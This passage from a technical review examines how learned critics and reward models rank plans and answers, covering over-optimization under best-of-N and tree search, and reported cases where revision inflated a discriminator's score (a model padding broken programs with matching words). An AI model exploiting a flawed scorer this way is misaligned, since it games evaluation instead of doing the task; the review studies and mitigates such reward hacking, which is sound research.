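Among the studies that executed their plans, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to VLWM. It uses ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. Its critic is a value function built on a four-billion-parameter language model. The critic reads the goal, the recent history and the current observation as text, and estimates the probability that the agent will finish the task. It learned from the successes and failures of the agent's own attempts, not from preference pairs.

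At each step the agent proposed four actions. Gao and colleagues executed each distinct action for one step in a copy of the simulator, and the critic scored the resulting states. The agent then took the action whose resulting state scored highest. The table gives the agent's success rate over 274 games.

| How the agent chose its action | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the four proposals | 56.9 |
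| Critic, with next states predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7 |
| Critic, with next states predicted by a trained world model | 66.4 |
| Critic, with real next states | 70.4 |

The 13.5-point gain with real next states did not come only from noticing when an action finished the task. An agent that looked one step ahead for a finishing move, and otherwise followed the majority, succeeded 59.5% of the time. But the real next states gave the agent information that a planner wouldn't have, such as what is inside a closed cabinet. When the researchers deleted newly revealed objects from the real observations, success fell to 59.1%. The 66.4% success rate with a trained world model is therefore the fairer estimate of what the critic adds to planning.

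Gao and colleagues tested the critic on 195 pairs of actions at randomly chosen states. To determine which action in each pair was better, they played each one out to the end three times and compared the success rates. The critic ordered only 57% of the pairs correctly, with a margin of error of about seven points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Three attempts give only a rough estimate of an action's chance of success, which makes the critic look less accurate than it is. Consider two actions, one that leads to success 60% of the time and another that does so 50% of the time. When three attempts with each produce different numbers of successes, the better action has more successes only about 63% of the time, so even a perfect critic would score about 63% on such pairs. Small advantages can also add up, since the agent has up to 40 steps to finish a task.

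### Score gaps as a sign of reliability

The critic was more reliable when the gap between its two scores was large. It ordered 53% of pairs correctly in the half with the smallest gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest. The median gap was only 0.008 on a scale where 1 means certain success. In 12 pairs, one action had succeeded in all three attempts and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of these pairs correctly. It can therefore recognize large differences in actual success, but a planner can't pick out such pairs in advance because it has only the critic's scores.

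Gao and colleagues used the gaps to weight the critic's comparisons when they trained the agent. They sorted the comparisons into three groups by gap size and checked how often following the critic led to a better real outcome in each group. Groups with a good record got more weight, and a group with fewer than 20 checked comparisons got none. A planner could use a similar record to decide when to act on its first choice and when to ask a person.

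The gaps between the costs that VLWM's critic assigns to plans don't estimate differences in their probability of success, so the critic would need its own record of how executed plans turned out. A large gap is also weaker evidence that one plan is better when there are thousands of candidates rather than four, because a wider search is more likely to include a plan whose cost is badly wrong.

### What executed plans leave untested

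These experiments need situations in which some candidates succeed and others fail. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) reports a test with 16 candidates per situation, but only six situations had both outcomes. In those six, a learned value scored a successful candidate above a failed one 54% of the time on average, compared with 40% for a vision-language model's estimate of progress. Six situations are too few to judge with much confidence how either score would perform elsewhere.

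The need to reset the world also rules out most real robots and kitchens. Zhang and Li took candidates only from the first decision of each episode, so their rankings don't show how well a score works later, when earlier mistakes have put the agent in an unusual state. They also executed each candidate to the end, whereas a closed-loop planner carries out only the beginning of a plan before replanning, and a plan that ends badly may still have a good first step.

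There appears to be no published experiment that executes all the written plans ranked by a preference-trained critic. ALFWorld would be a practical place to run one, since Gao and colleagues were able to copy the simulator at any step and execute each alternative. VLWM would propose complete plans and predict their outcomes, and a program would translate its sentences into the simulator's commands. Researchers could then compare VLWM's critic's first choice with the plans that finished the task.

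## Experiments that increase the search effort

Executing a fixed set of plans shows how well a scoring function ranks those plans, but a planner that searches harder will find others. Several research groups have therefore kept the scoring function fixed, given the planner more candidates or more rounds of improvement, and compared the plans' scores with their real results. Both usually improve at first. If the scores keep improving after the real results level off or worsen, the search is *over-optimizing*.

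### Ninety steps of gradient search

Liu and colleagues measured this in Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a place shown in an image. They used H-JEPA, a planner with world models at three time scales. The upper two levels choose subgoals, and the lowest chooses movements to reach them. Each level starts from random action sequences and improves them with up to 90 steps of gradient search. The score is the squared latent distance between the predicted result and the goal. The "critic" in CriticJEPA, their own method, is therefore a frozen world model combined with a distance, and does not involve preference pairs.

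At 720 points where the robot had to replan, the researchers took plans from different stages of the search and executed each one from the same saved state.

| Gradient steps | Real error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

Over the whole search, optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Subtracting it from the real error gives the predicted error, which fell by 10 points, from 16.7 to 6.7. The real error fell by only 1.9, all of it in the first 10 steps. Real error here is the latent distance between the state the robot reached and the subgoal, so the experiment isolates the world model's mistakes. It doesn't test whether latent distance is a good measure of progress through a maze.

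The study also compared eight candidates from each of three sources at 300 saved states. A random choice would pick the best of the eight 12.5% of the time.

| Source of candidates | Rank correlation | Picked the best (%) | Real error of the pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0 | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 1.9 |
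| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The score ranked recorded movements most accurately, but the ones it picked ended farthest from the subgoal, because the recordings matched the robot's starting state but not where it had to go. The zero correlation for gradient search may be partly due to the candidates being similar, since each was the best result of a separate search from 100 starting points. Similarity wouldn't explain why their optimism was more than nine times that of the recordings.

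Adding more starting sequences didn't help either. H-JEPA solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the same 50 tasks in three runs. It averaged 70% in three further runs with five times as many starting sequences at the lowest level. Over the first three runs, it solved 92% of the tasks at least once, so the planner could find a successful plan for most of them but didn't do so reliably. Top-level subgoals inside walls caused some of the failures. On tasks that the planner solved in some runs but not others, 2.34% of these subgoals corresponded to positions inside walls in failed runs, compared with 0.89% in successful runs.

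### Better proposals and a short refinement

Optimism was low for learned proposals and high after a long search, so Liu and colleagues start from good proposals and refine them only briefly. At each level, a network learns to propose action sequences from the current state and the goal. It learns from recordings without rewards. The state at the end of each stretch of a recording serves as the goal, so every stretch is an example of how to reach a goal.

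The planner then refines each proposal $a_0$ for a few gradient steps by minimizing

$$C(a) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\lVert a - a_0\rVert^2$$

where $C$ is the usual cost, $n$ is the number of action values in the plan and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The second term penalizes moving far from the proposal. The final choice among the refined plans uses $C$ alone. The table shows results on the standard maze tasks for three separately trained world models.

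| Planner | Success (%) | Computation per episode (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's gradient search | 67.6 | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7 | 0.25 |
| Lowest-cost proposal | 78.7 | 1.62 |
| Lowest-cost proposal after five steps of refinement | 89.1 | 5.11 |

On one of the world models, the researchers varied only the number of refinement steps. The success rate was 84.0% with no steps, 94.7% with two, 91.3% with ten and 90.7% with twenty. Each figure comes from 150 episodes, so the decline after two steps could be chance, but the extra steps brought no benefit. Because $\lambda$ stayed at 0.1 throughout, these results don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of stopping early.

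The gain depends on the task. On Push-T, success rose from 43.3% to 57.3% with a two-level hierarchy and from 9.3% to 22.7% with three levels. On a cube-moving task, a single proposal succeeded every time, so scoring could not improve the result. With two levels, the refined version succeeded only 92.0% of the time, though it also had fewer candidates. Most of the work the method requires comes before planning, since each world model needs its own proposers and recordings that show how to reach the kinds of goals it will face.

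VLWM's proposer already takes the goal into account, and its planner doesn't follow gradients, but its search can still over-optimize by comparing too many candidates. The best measurements of this effect come from chatbots.

### The rise and fall of best-of-N

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI ran the standard experiment on over-optimizing a preference-trained score, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used a small model to pick the best of N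 answers and measured the gold reward of the answer it picked.

As N grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell. The curve followed a simple formula,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward over a single answer and $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the proposer, calculated with the best-of-N formula given earlier. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Setting the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The gain is back to zero at twice that distance.

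Small changes in the coefficients can greatly change the number of candidates at which the gain peaks. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 (invented values), the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead, it peaks at 0.625 with only about 12. With 1,400 candidates, this second critic's choice would be no better than a candidate picked at random.

Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data with N up to 1,000 and then tested it with N up to 60,000, so the test was a real prediction. They also varied the conditions:

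- Larger reward models led to higher gold rewards, and both coefficients changed smoothly with size.
- More training pairs also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.
- Training four times on the same pairs didn't change the gold reward, whereas training once on four times as many pairs raised it substantially.
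- A larger proposer gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Better proposals didn't make a longer search safer.

The downturn also shows that the reward models' errors were not all independent and normally distributed. The earlier calculation with 20 and 1,000 candidates assumed errors of that kind, and in it the chosen plan kept getting better.

The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, and its gold reward was only another model's score. The small reward models also had the advantage of learning from pairs of answers by the same kind of model whose answers they later ranked. VLWM's critic doesn't have this advantage, so an engineer can't use the coefficients for chatbots to judge whether 20 plans are too many or too few.

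### How much search the training pairs can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of training pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, based on a simplified model of the problem. Suppose the training data contain $M$ comparisons. These mention at most $2M$ answers, of which a fraction $p$ would suit a given prompt. In the model, the data reveal nothing about any other answer, so the critic can only help to find the best of about $2pM$ answers. If the true values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ answers is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ better than average. A search that stays within a divergence of $K$ from the proposer also can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together these give

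$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the limit on the gain stops rising, and any further search risks over-optimization. If every answer suits every prompt ($p = 1$), raising the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises this limit by only about 21%. The number of candidates worth comparing grows much faster, because the divergence of best-of-N is roughly the logarithm of N. According to the model's upper and lower bounds, that number grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of comparisons and at most in proportion to it.

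To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons. The fit held with noisy labels and with a search method other than best-of-N.

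The close fit is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the model's explanation of it. A real network learns general features from its pairs and can judge answers it has never seen, which the model rules out. For VLWM's critic, $p$ is also unknown and could be tiny, since training on a pair about bicycle tyres may do little to help it judge plans for cooking rice. Adding pairs for goals that users never ask about would then increase $M$ without supporting any more search.

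### Making the choice less greedy

If a critic is wrong about its top-ranked plans, the planner can choose the top plan less often. In *soft best-of-N*, the planner draws $N$ candidates and chooses candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda S_i}$, where $S_i$ is its score (higher is better). The choice is uniformly random when $\lambda$ is zero and approaches ordinary best-of-N as $\lambda$ grows. With scores of 4, 3 and 0 and $\lambda = 1$, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. Like the temperature in model-predictive path integral control, $\lambda$ has to fit the scale of the critic's scores.

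*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests this method and gives a procedure, HedgeTune, for choosing $\lambda$ or $N$. In the first test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made a higher score mean a lower true reward only among the highest-scoring 5% of answers. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the right $\lambda$ earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

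A second test used small networks as reward models, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. The networks then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When best-of-N over-optimized, the right $\lambda$ reached the peak reward and avoided the fall, and so did ordinary best-of-N with the right $N$. When the learned score conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best $\lambda$ was zero, which means ignoring the critic.

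HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with known true rewards to find the right setting. A slower and more expensive judge can supply these rewards for a chatbot, but for a planner, someone has to execute a sample of plans. They may have to do so again after replacing the proposer, because the new proposer's top-ranked plans could contain different mistakes.

The same paper presents a theorem that would make this calibration easy, but the theorem is too strong. It states that as $N$ grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward is. Suppose a critic ranks all of the proposer's plans, and the plans that work are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then succeeds 40% of the time with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with fifty and 99% with 5,000. The theorem does hold if true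 reward rises to a single peak along the critic's ranking and then falls. Without evidence of that, an engineer who sees success rise or fall up to 50 candidates can't conclude that larger pools will follow the same trend.

### Pessimism and ensembles

Another approach is to lower the scores that are most likely to be wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* also found that the benefit of ordinary best-of-N rises and then falls as N grows. It proposes pessimism as the remedy, which fits the view that the decline comes from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Byrnes's objection applies here too, because penalizing unfamiliar plans also discourages inventive ones.

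A blunter precaution is to limit how far the system may depart from the proposer. When Gao and colleagues used a reward model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, they tried penalizing divergence from the initial model. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training earlier would have. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

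An *ensemble* combines several separately trained critics, on the assumption that they won't all overvalue the same bad plan. It helps less when the critics share more of their errors. In the earlier example where true value and error both have a variance of 1, the plan that a single critic picks from 20 candidates has an average true value of 1.32. Averaging five critics with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.2 and raises that value to 1.70. If the critics share 80% of their error variance, averaging leaves an error variance of 0.84 and the value rises only to 1.38. Five critics trained on the same pairs may well be closer to the second case.

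Shared errors also limited Lu and colleagues' ensemble of three world models, which used three times as many rollouts and gained only half a percentage point on average. For VLWM, an ensemble of critics would need less compute than an ensemble of world models, because all the critics could evaluate the same rollouts and each has only an eighth as many parameters as the world model.

### How accurate a critic must be for tree search

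Tree search depends more on accurate scores than best-of-N does, because it prunes plans at every step. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White et al., 2024), by a different group from VLWM's developers, tested how accurate the scores have to be before tree search is worth using.

The plans in this study were computer programs, either database queries or short scripts that solved school mathematics problems. One language model wrote all the programs, and a *discriminator* scored them, as a critic would. The researchers compared three planning methods. Reranking is best-of-N with a few complete programs. Iterative correction has the language model revise the best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search extends the most promising partial program, completes it in several ways and uses the best score among the completions.

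The first experiment simulated discriminators of different quality. A program that knew the right answer returned the correct score with a chosen probability and the opposite score otherwise. When the score was correct at most 80% of the time, tree search consistently did worse than the other two methods. At 90%, it improved sharply and began to outperform them.

In a second set of experiments, the discriminators were real language models. The researchers asked each one whether a program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, so these discriminators weren't trained on preference pairs. The table shows the results with CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming, on a set of database questions called Spider. Without any search, the language model's first-choice program was right 62.3% of the time.

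| Discriminator | Accuracy on right–wrong pairs | Reranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 57.5 | 51.7 | 55.5 |
| Fine-tuned version | 69.7 | 61.5 | 51.7 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuned version that sees execution results | 88.5 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Simulated, always right | 100 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |

With the two weaker discriminators, every kind of search did worse than no search. With the third, search helped, but the simplest method helped most. Another discriminator, based on GPT-3.5, reached 90.0% accuracy, but tree search still did no better than reranking (66.0% against 67.0%), so 90% accuracy was not enough in practice. The simulated discriminator made its mistakes at random, whereas a real one may make the same mistake on every similar program, and a longer search gives it more similar programs to score.

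Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods in the simulations. On Bird, a harder set of database questions, reranking with the discriminator that saw execution results took an average of 16 seconds per question. Tree search with the same discriminator took 266 seconds and was less accurate. All the language models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and better ones could now pass the threshold. Comparison with reranking is still a sensible test for any planner that uses its critic to prune.

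### When revision raises the score and ruins the plan

Chen and colleagues also examined the 37 Spider questions that reranking answered correctly and iterative correction, with the best discriminator in the table, did not. In 15 of them, iterative correction found the right query but then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

The most extreme case came from the mathematics problems, where the language model solved 39.4% without search. Iterative correction solved only 10.2% when CodeLlama-13B scored its own revisions. The model often copied the old program instead of fixing it and added an explanation in English. The explanation raised the score because it shared words with the problem, but the result could no longer run as a program. VLWM's rollouts mix facts with remarks on progress, so a planner that revised its plans to lower the critic's cost might similarly add reassuring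 remarks without improving the plan.

A simple check removed most of the damage. The researchers gave a score of zero to any program that wouldn't run, and also showed the discriminator the output of those that did. Iterative correction then solved 42.2% of the problems. On Bird, the check alone raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on pairs from 49.4% to 78.8%. Running a program is usually quick, but some queries on large databases took more than ten minutes, so the researchers set a limit of 60 seconds. No equivalent check covers everything in a household plan, but a program could still reject plans with obvious faults, such as taking eggs out of a pan before putting any in.

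Fine-tuning the discriminators is the closest these studies come to retraining a critic on plans that fooled it. The discriminators learned to tell correct programs from wrong ones that the language model had written itself. Their accuracy on pairs rose from 58.2% to 69.7% on Spider and from 49.4% to 62.1% on Bird. The final results improved much less. With reranking, success on Bird rose from 13.3% to 14.3%, still below the 16.0% that the language model achieved without search.

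But the wrong programs in that training were ordinary samples, not programs that a search had selected because of a mistaken score. RP1's developers did retrain on their planner's own attempts, but they did so to correct the world model's mistakes. Applying this method to a preference-trained critic would mean executing the plans with the lowest costs, pairing those that failed with successful plans for the same goals, and training the critic again. A new search would then be needed to find out whether the critic had improved or was only making different mistakes.

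### Errors that build up from step to step

Later work found a similar problem with scorers built specifically for step-by-step search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested process reward models and value models, which here estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, guided search did better than independent sampling when the number of samples was small, but it improved more slowly as samples were added and eventually fell behind. By discarding partial solutions that could have succeeded, guided search lost some of the variety that independent sampling keeps.

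*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) explains how the errors accumulate. If the search keeps only the highest-scoring beginning at each step, it loses the right one as soon as one wrong beginning is scored above it. If the search keeps $w$ beginnings, $w$ wrong ones must be scored above the right one to eliminate it. Suppose the right beginning is compared with 20 wrong ones at each step, and each wrong one has a 5% chance of getting a higher score. A search that keeps one beginning loses the right one 64% of the time at the first step. A search that keeps four loses it 1.6% of the time at each step, or about 15% of the time over ten steps.

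This calculation assumes independent errors. If one misleading phrase raises the scores of many wrong beginnings at once, those beginnings can fill all four places. Considering more rivals per step also increases the risk. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyses this bias and finds a critical beam width beyond which widening the search further gives worse results. It treats the best-of-N experiments of Gao and colleagues as the special case of a one-step search.

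In some problems, no practical beam width is enough. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example with $H$-step solutions where beam search discards the right first step at every width up to $2^{H/2-1}$, or 524,288 beams for a 40-step solution. The score in this example is an exact value function, but it is suited to sampling good answers, not to finding the single best one. A score that averages over possible continuations can favour a beginning with many fairly good endings over a beginning with one excellent ending.

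### More candidates or longer rollouts

Robot experiments suggest that a few good proposals can be enough. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, to propose eight action sequences at each decision. A world model predicted the result of each sequence, and they scored it by the smallest latent distance between any of its predicted states and a subgoal five steps ahead. Across 16 simulated tasks, choosing among the eight raised success from 65% to 77% and did not lower it on any task.

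On the seven tasks with the most room for improvement, the researchers tried 1, 8, 16 and 32 candidates. Success peaked at 16, and they describe no sharp fall after that, so the limit may be the quality of the proposer's candidates rather than over-optimization. The comparison with the real simulator also suggests this. With eight candidates, choosing with the world model achieved 82% of the gain from testing the same candidates in the simulator, so a better score could add little. On tasks with new objects or movements, where the proposer almost never succeeded by itself, choosing among its proposals raised success only from 2.5% to 6.2%.

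A wide search sometimes does better than choosing among a few good proposals. On four variations of familiar tasks, a cross-entropy search that scored hundreds of candidates per decision succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% for choosing among the eight proposals. Both methods took their subgoals from an expert's solution to the same episode. With targets that close, the score evidently remained reliable under a much wider search, and the familiar-looking proposals were the weaker part of the system.

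Extra candidates did not help when the target was farther away. On three tasks that the planner always failed, Alrasheed and colleagues increased the number of candidates tenfold, and it still failed in all 60 episodes. Using the computation for longer rollouts worked better. With only an image of the finished task as its target, a planner that compared 100 candidates over five steps succeeded in 30% of episodes. With 17 candidates over thirty steps, which takes about the same computation, it succeeded in 47%. Comparing 100 candidates over thirty steps took six times as much computation and raised the success rate only to 52%.

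Better prediction wouldn't have made up for the short rollouts. The researchers replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and measured true distances instead of latent ones. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five to twenty steps ahead. After five steps, most candidates are about equally far from a distant target, and a necessary detour, such as moving the gripper round an object before grasping it, can increase the distance at first. VLWM avoids this problem when it compares complete plans, because each rollout continues to the end. The problem would return if its planner pruned partial plans to save time, as in the earlier example of replacing a tap.

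## Whether critics improve the final result

A critic can rank plans well without making the planner more successful, as happened with the reachability costs that Zhang and Li rebuilt for PointMaze. Measuring what a critic adds therefore requires comparing complete planners, but these comparisons can mislead because the planners often differ in other ways. A planner with a critic usually also considers more candidates than one without, and training the critic sometimes changes how the world model represents states. The cleanest test would give two planners the same candidates and rollouts, with one choosing by the critic's score and the other at random.

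### PlannerArena

Chen and colleagues tested VLWM's complete planner in a human evaluation called PlannerArena. An annotator watches a video that stops just before the first step of a task, reads a goal such as building floating shelves, and picks which of two plans from unnamed sources they would rather follow. Five annotators judged 550 pairs, based on videos from three datasets.

The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings. Every source of plans starts at 1000 and gains points when its plan wins, with more points for an unexpected win. The last column of the table averages the win rates on the three datasets.

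| Source of the plan | Elo rating | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLWM, critic minimizing cost | 1261 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1099 | 71 |
| VLWM, critic maximizing cost | 992 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 974 | 30 |
| Steps annotated in the dataset | 952 | 52 |
| PerceptionLM (8B) | 721 | 25 |

The paper's abstract reports that system-2 planning, VLWM's search mode, improves the Elo score by 27% over system-1. This is the ratio of 1261 to 992, and such a ratio has no clear meaning because the starting value of 1000 is arbitrary. If every source had started at 2000, the same battles would have given ratings of 2261 and 1992, an improvement of 14%. The difference of 269 points is more informative, because Elo ratings convert differences into expected win rates:

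$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-269/400}} \approx 0.82$$

But the 82% doesn't measure the gain over ordinary generation either, because no contestant in PlannerArena is VLWM writing a single plan without search. Elsewhere in the paper, "system-1" means this direct mode. In the results table, however, the row labelled "VLWM System-1*" is the version that, according to the text and caption, uses a critic to maximize cost. The comparison is therefore between the plans the critic gives the lowest costs and those it gives the highest. Some of the high-cost plans printed in the paper are partly gibberish, such as a fish curry recipe with the step "AddTransition metal pieces".

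The result shows that the critic's scores are related to what people prefer, since otherwise its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring plans would win equally often. How much the critic improves on an ordinary plan depends on how quality varies among the 20 candidates. If quality is spread evenly around the average, an ordinary plan might fall halfway between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring plans on the Elo scale, and the highest-scoring plan would beat it about 68% of the time. If most of the 20 plans are about equally good and a few are garbled, the highest-scoring plan would hardly be better than an ordinary one. Annotators could settle the question by comparing the highest-scoring plan with one drawn at random from the same 20.

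The ratings are also imprecise. Chen and colleagues write that people generally preferred the cost-maximizing plans to the annotated steps, and the Elo ratings are consistent with this (992 against 952), but the annotated steps had the higher win rate on all three datasets. Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, and at the researchers' settings one loss to the cost-maximizing version would have lowered the top-rated version's rating by about 26 points. The annotators also disagreed on some pairs. In a sample shared by three annotators, all three seem to have made the same choice for 72% of the pairs, so any two of them agreed about 81% of the time on average.

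VLWM's lead over the other models can't be credited to the critic alone. The researchers fine-tuned VLWM and let it choose from 20 plans, whereas they prompted the other models without examples or further training. Even so, Llama 4 Maverick had a higher win rate than VLWM on one dataset, CrossTask (89.6% against 70.6%). The annotated steps are a weak standard, since some are little more than labels. For the shelves, they include "cut shelve" twice and never mention a bracket. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so PlannerArena measures which instructions look better to follow.

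The paper doesn't make clear which critic it used. The text describes one with eight billion parameters, but the results table lists one with one billion. The paper gives training details only for the smaller critic, which also found the end of 96.9% of the video plans in the fixed-plan tests.

VLWM appears not to have used a critic on two other benchmarks. In Visual Planning for Assistance, a model predicts the next three or four steps of a task from video of its beginning. VLWM predicted all three steps correctly for 27.9% of the videos in the COIN dataset, compared with 21.8% for the best earlier system, and its average gain over four settings was 3.2 points. Chen and colleagues describe fine-tuning VLWM for this test but mention neither a search nor a critic. The same is true of RoboVQA, a set of questions about robot tasks, on which VLWM had the highest score for word overlap with the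 reference answers. These results are evidence for VLWM's training data and world model.

### Agents that can try again

*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic on preference pairs and compared agents with and without it. It has no learned world model. Instead, a language model acts in a simulated environment, such as an online shop, and the critic scores the whole attempt, including what the agent saw after each action. This is easier than scoring a predicted rollout, because the recorded consequences really happened. But the agent must be able to make several attempts and keep only the best, which it couldn't do in a real shop if each attempt ended in a purchase.

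The researchers produced the training pairs without human labels:

1. A language model invents a task for the environment and tries to carry it out.
2. It reads the record of its attempt and rewrites the task to match what it achieved, so that the attempt counts as a success.
3. It changes some of the actions and runs the altered sequence in the environment to get a failed attempt at the same task.
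4. A vision-language model with three billion parameters learns to score the success above the failure, using the logistic loss.

The goals come from the results, as in VLWM's data, but the failures are more realistic than VLWM's shuffled plans because the environment determined what the altered actions led to.

The researchers tested the critic with four language models as agents. The tasks were shopping, simulated school science experiments, and the Game of 24, in which the agent combines four numbers to make 24. The critic could compare up to 10 attempts in the first two tasks and up to 100 in the third. The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

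| Agent | One random sample | Most probable actions | Best-of-N | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 38.0 | 37.5 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 27.0 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | 12.2 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 15.2 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

The first column is a good control for the critic's choices because choosing at random among ten independent attempts gives the same average score as making one attempt. If the researchers sampled the attempts for best-of-N in the same way as the single ones, all of its 7 to 14 point advantage comes from the critic's choices. For the three smaller agents, best-of-N's advantage over taking the most probable actions is smaller. For the largest agent, that advantage disappears on familiar science tasks (57.3 against 57.2).

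Tree search is harder to interpret because it also changes which attempts the agent makes. One experiment helps separate the two effects. On familiar science tasks with Phi-3 as the agent, the researchers replaced the trained critic with Llama 3 (70B), prompted to score the attempts.

| Scorer | Best-of-N | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B), prompted | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Critic trained on pairs (3B) | 20.0 | 28.3 |

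Without either scorer, the agent earned 9.6 by taking its most probable actions. Switching from best-of-N to tree search added 8 to 10 points. Replacing the prompted model with the trained critic added 4 points with best-of-N and fewer than 2 with tree search, so most of the gain doesn't depend on preference training. The trained critic's main advantage is that it does slightly better than the prompted model with about a twentieth of the parameters.

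The researchers also trained the critic's base model to imitate the successful attempts. It scored 18.6, compared with 28.3 for the agent using tree search, and they conclude that learning to judge is easier than learning to act. But the imitation-trained model had only one attempt at each task, while the tree search agent had up to ten and used a different language model to propose actions. When the agent used best-of-N instead of tree search, the gap was only 1.4 points.

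ARMAP also tests adding penalties to a learned score, which Chen and colleagues suggest for VLWM but don't try. In the online shop, the ARMAP researchers subtracted a penalty for the product's price. With tree search, the average price fell from 97.9 to 69.0, and the score for matching the customer's request fell from 66.8 to 62.4. A penalty on the number of actions shortened the attempts from 4.5 actions to 4.0 and lowered the score by only 1.3 points. Both quantities were easy to read from the record of the attempt, unlike a flood that is missing from a rollout.

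### Adding a path cost to latent distance

The best attempt to separate the effects of a preference-trained critic comes from Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traj-LeWM*. They start from LeWorldModel, whose planner uses the cross-entropy method and scores a plan by the squared latent distance between its final predicted state and the goal. They add a small network that scores the whole path:

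$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell\!\left(z_t,\; z_{t+1}-z_t,\; z_g-z_t,\; \tfrac{t}{T-1}\right)$$

Here $z_t$ is the vector for the state at step $t$, $z_g$ is the vector for the goal, and $\ell$ is the network. For each step, the network takes as input the current state, the change to the next state, the difference from the goal and the position in the sequence. The formula averages the network's outputs over the steps, so a path isn't penalized just for being longer.

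The network learns from three kinds of preference pair, each with an expert's recorded trajectory as the better member. In the first kind, the worse member is the same trajectory with the wrong goal. In the second, it is a copy with random noise added to every state except the first and last. For the third, the planner tries 200 tasks in the simulator after each round of training, and each failure is paired with the expert's solution to the same task.

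This third step comes close to retraining a critic on bad plans that it had rated well. But the researchers deliberately left the path cost out of the planner while collecting the failures, so the pairs contain bad plans that latent distance had rated well. The critic doesn't learn from them which bad paths the planner would find if it searched for a low path cost.

To put the path cost, whose scale is largely arbitrary, on the same footing as latent distance, Traj-LeWM measures the spread of both over a set of candidates:

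$$C = C_{\text{end}} + \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{IQR}(C_{\text{end}})}{\mathrm{IQR}(S)}\,S$$

where $C_{\text{end}}$ is the latent distance and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. If the middle half of the latent distances spans 4 and that of the path costs spans 0.2, the path cost is multiplied by 20 before $\lambda$ sets its weight. The researchers used weights between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the task.

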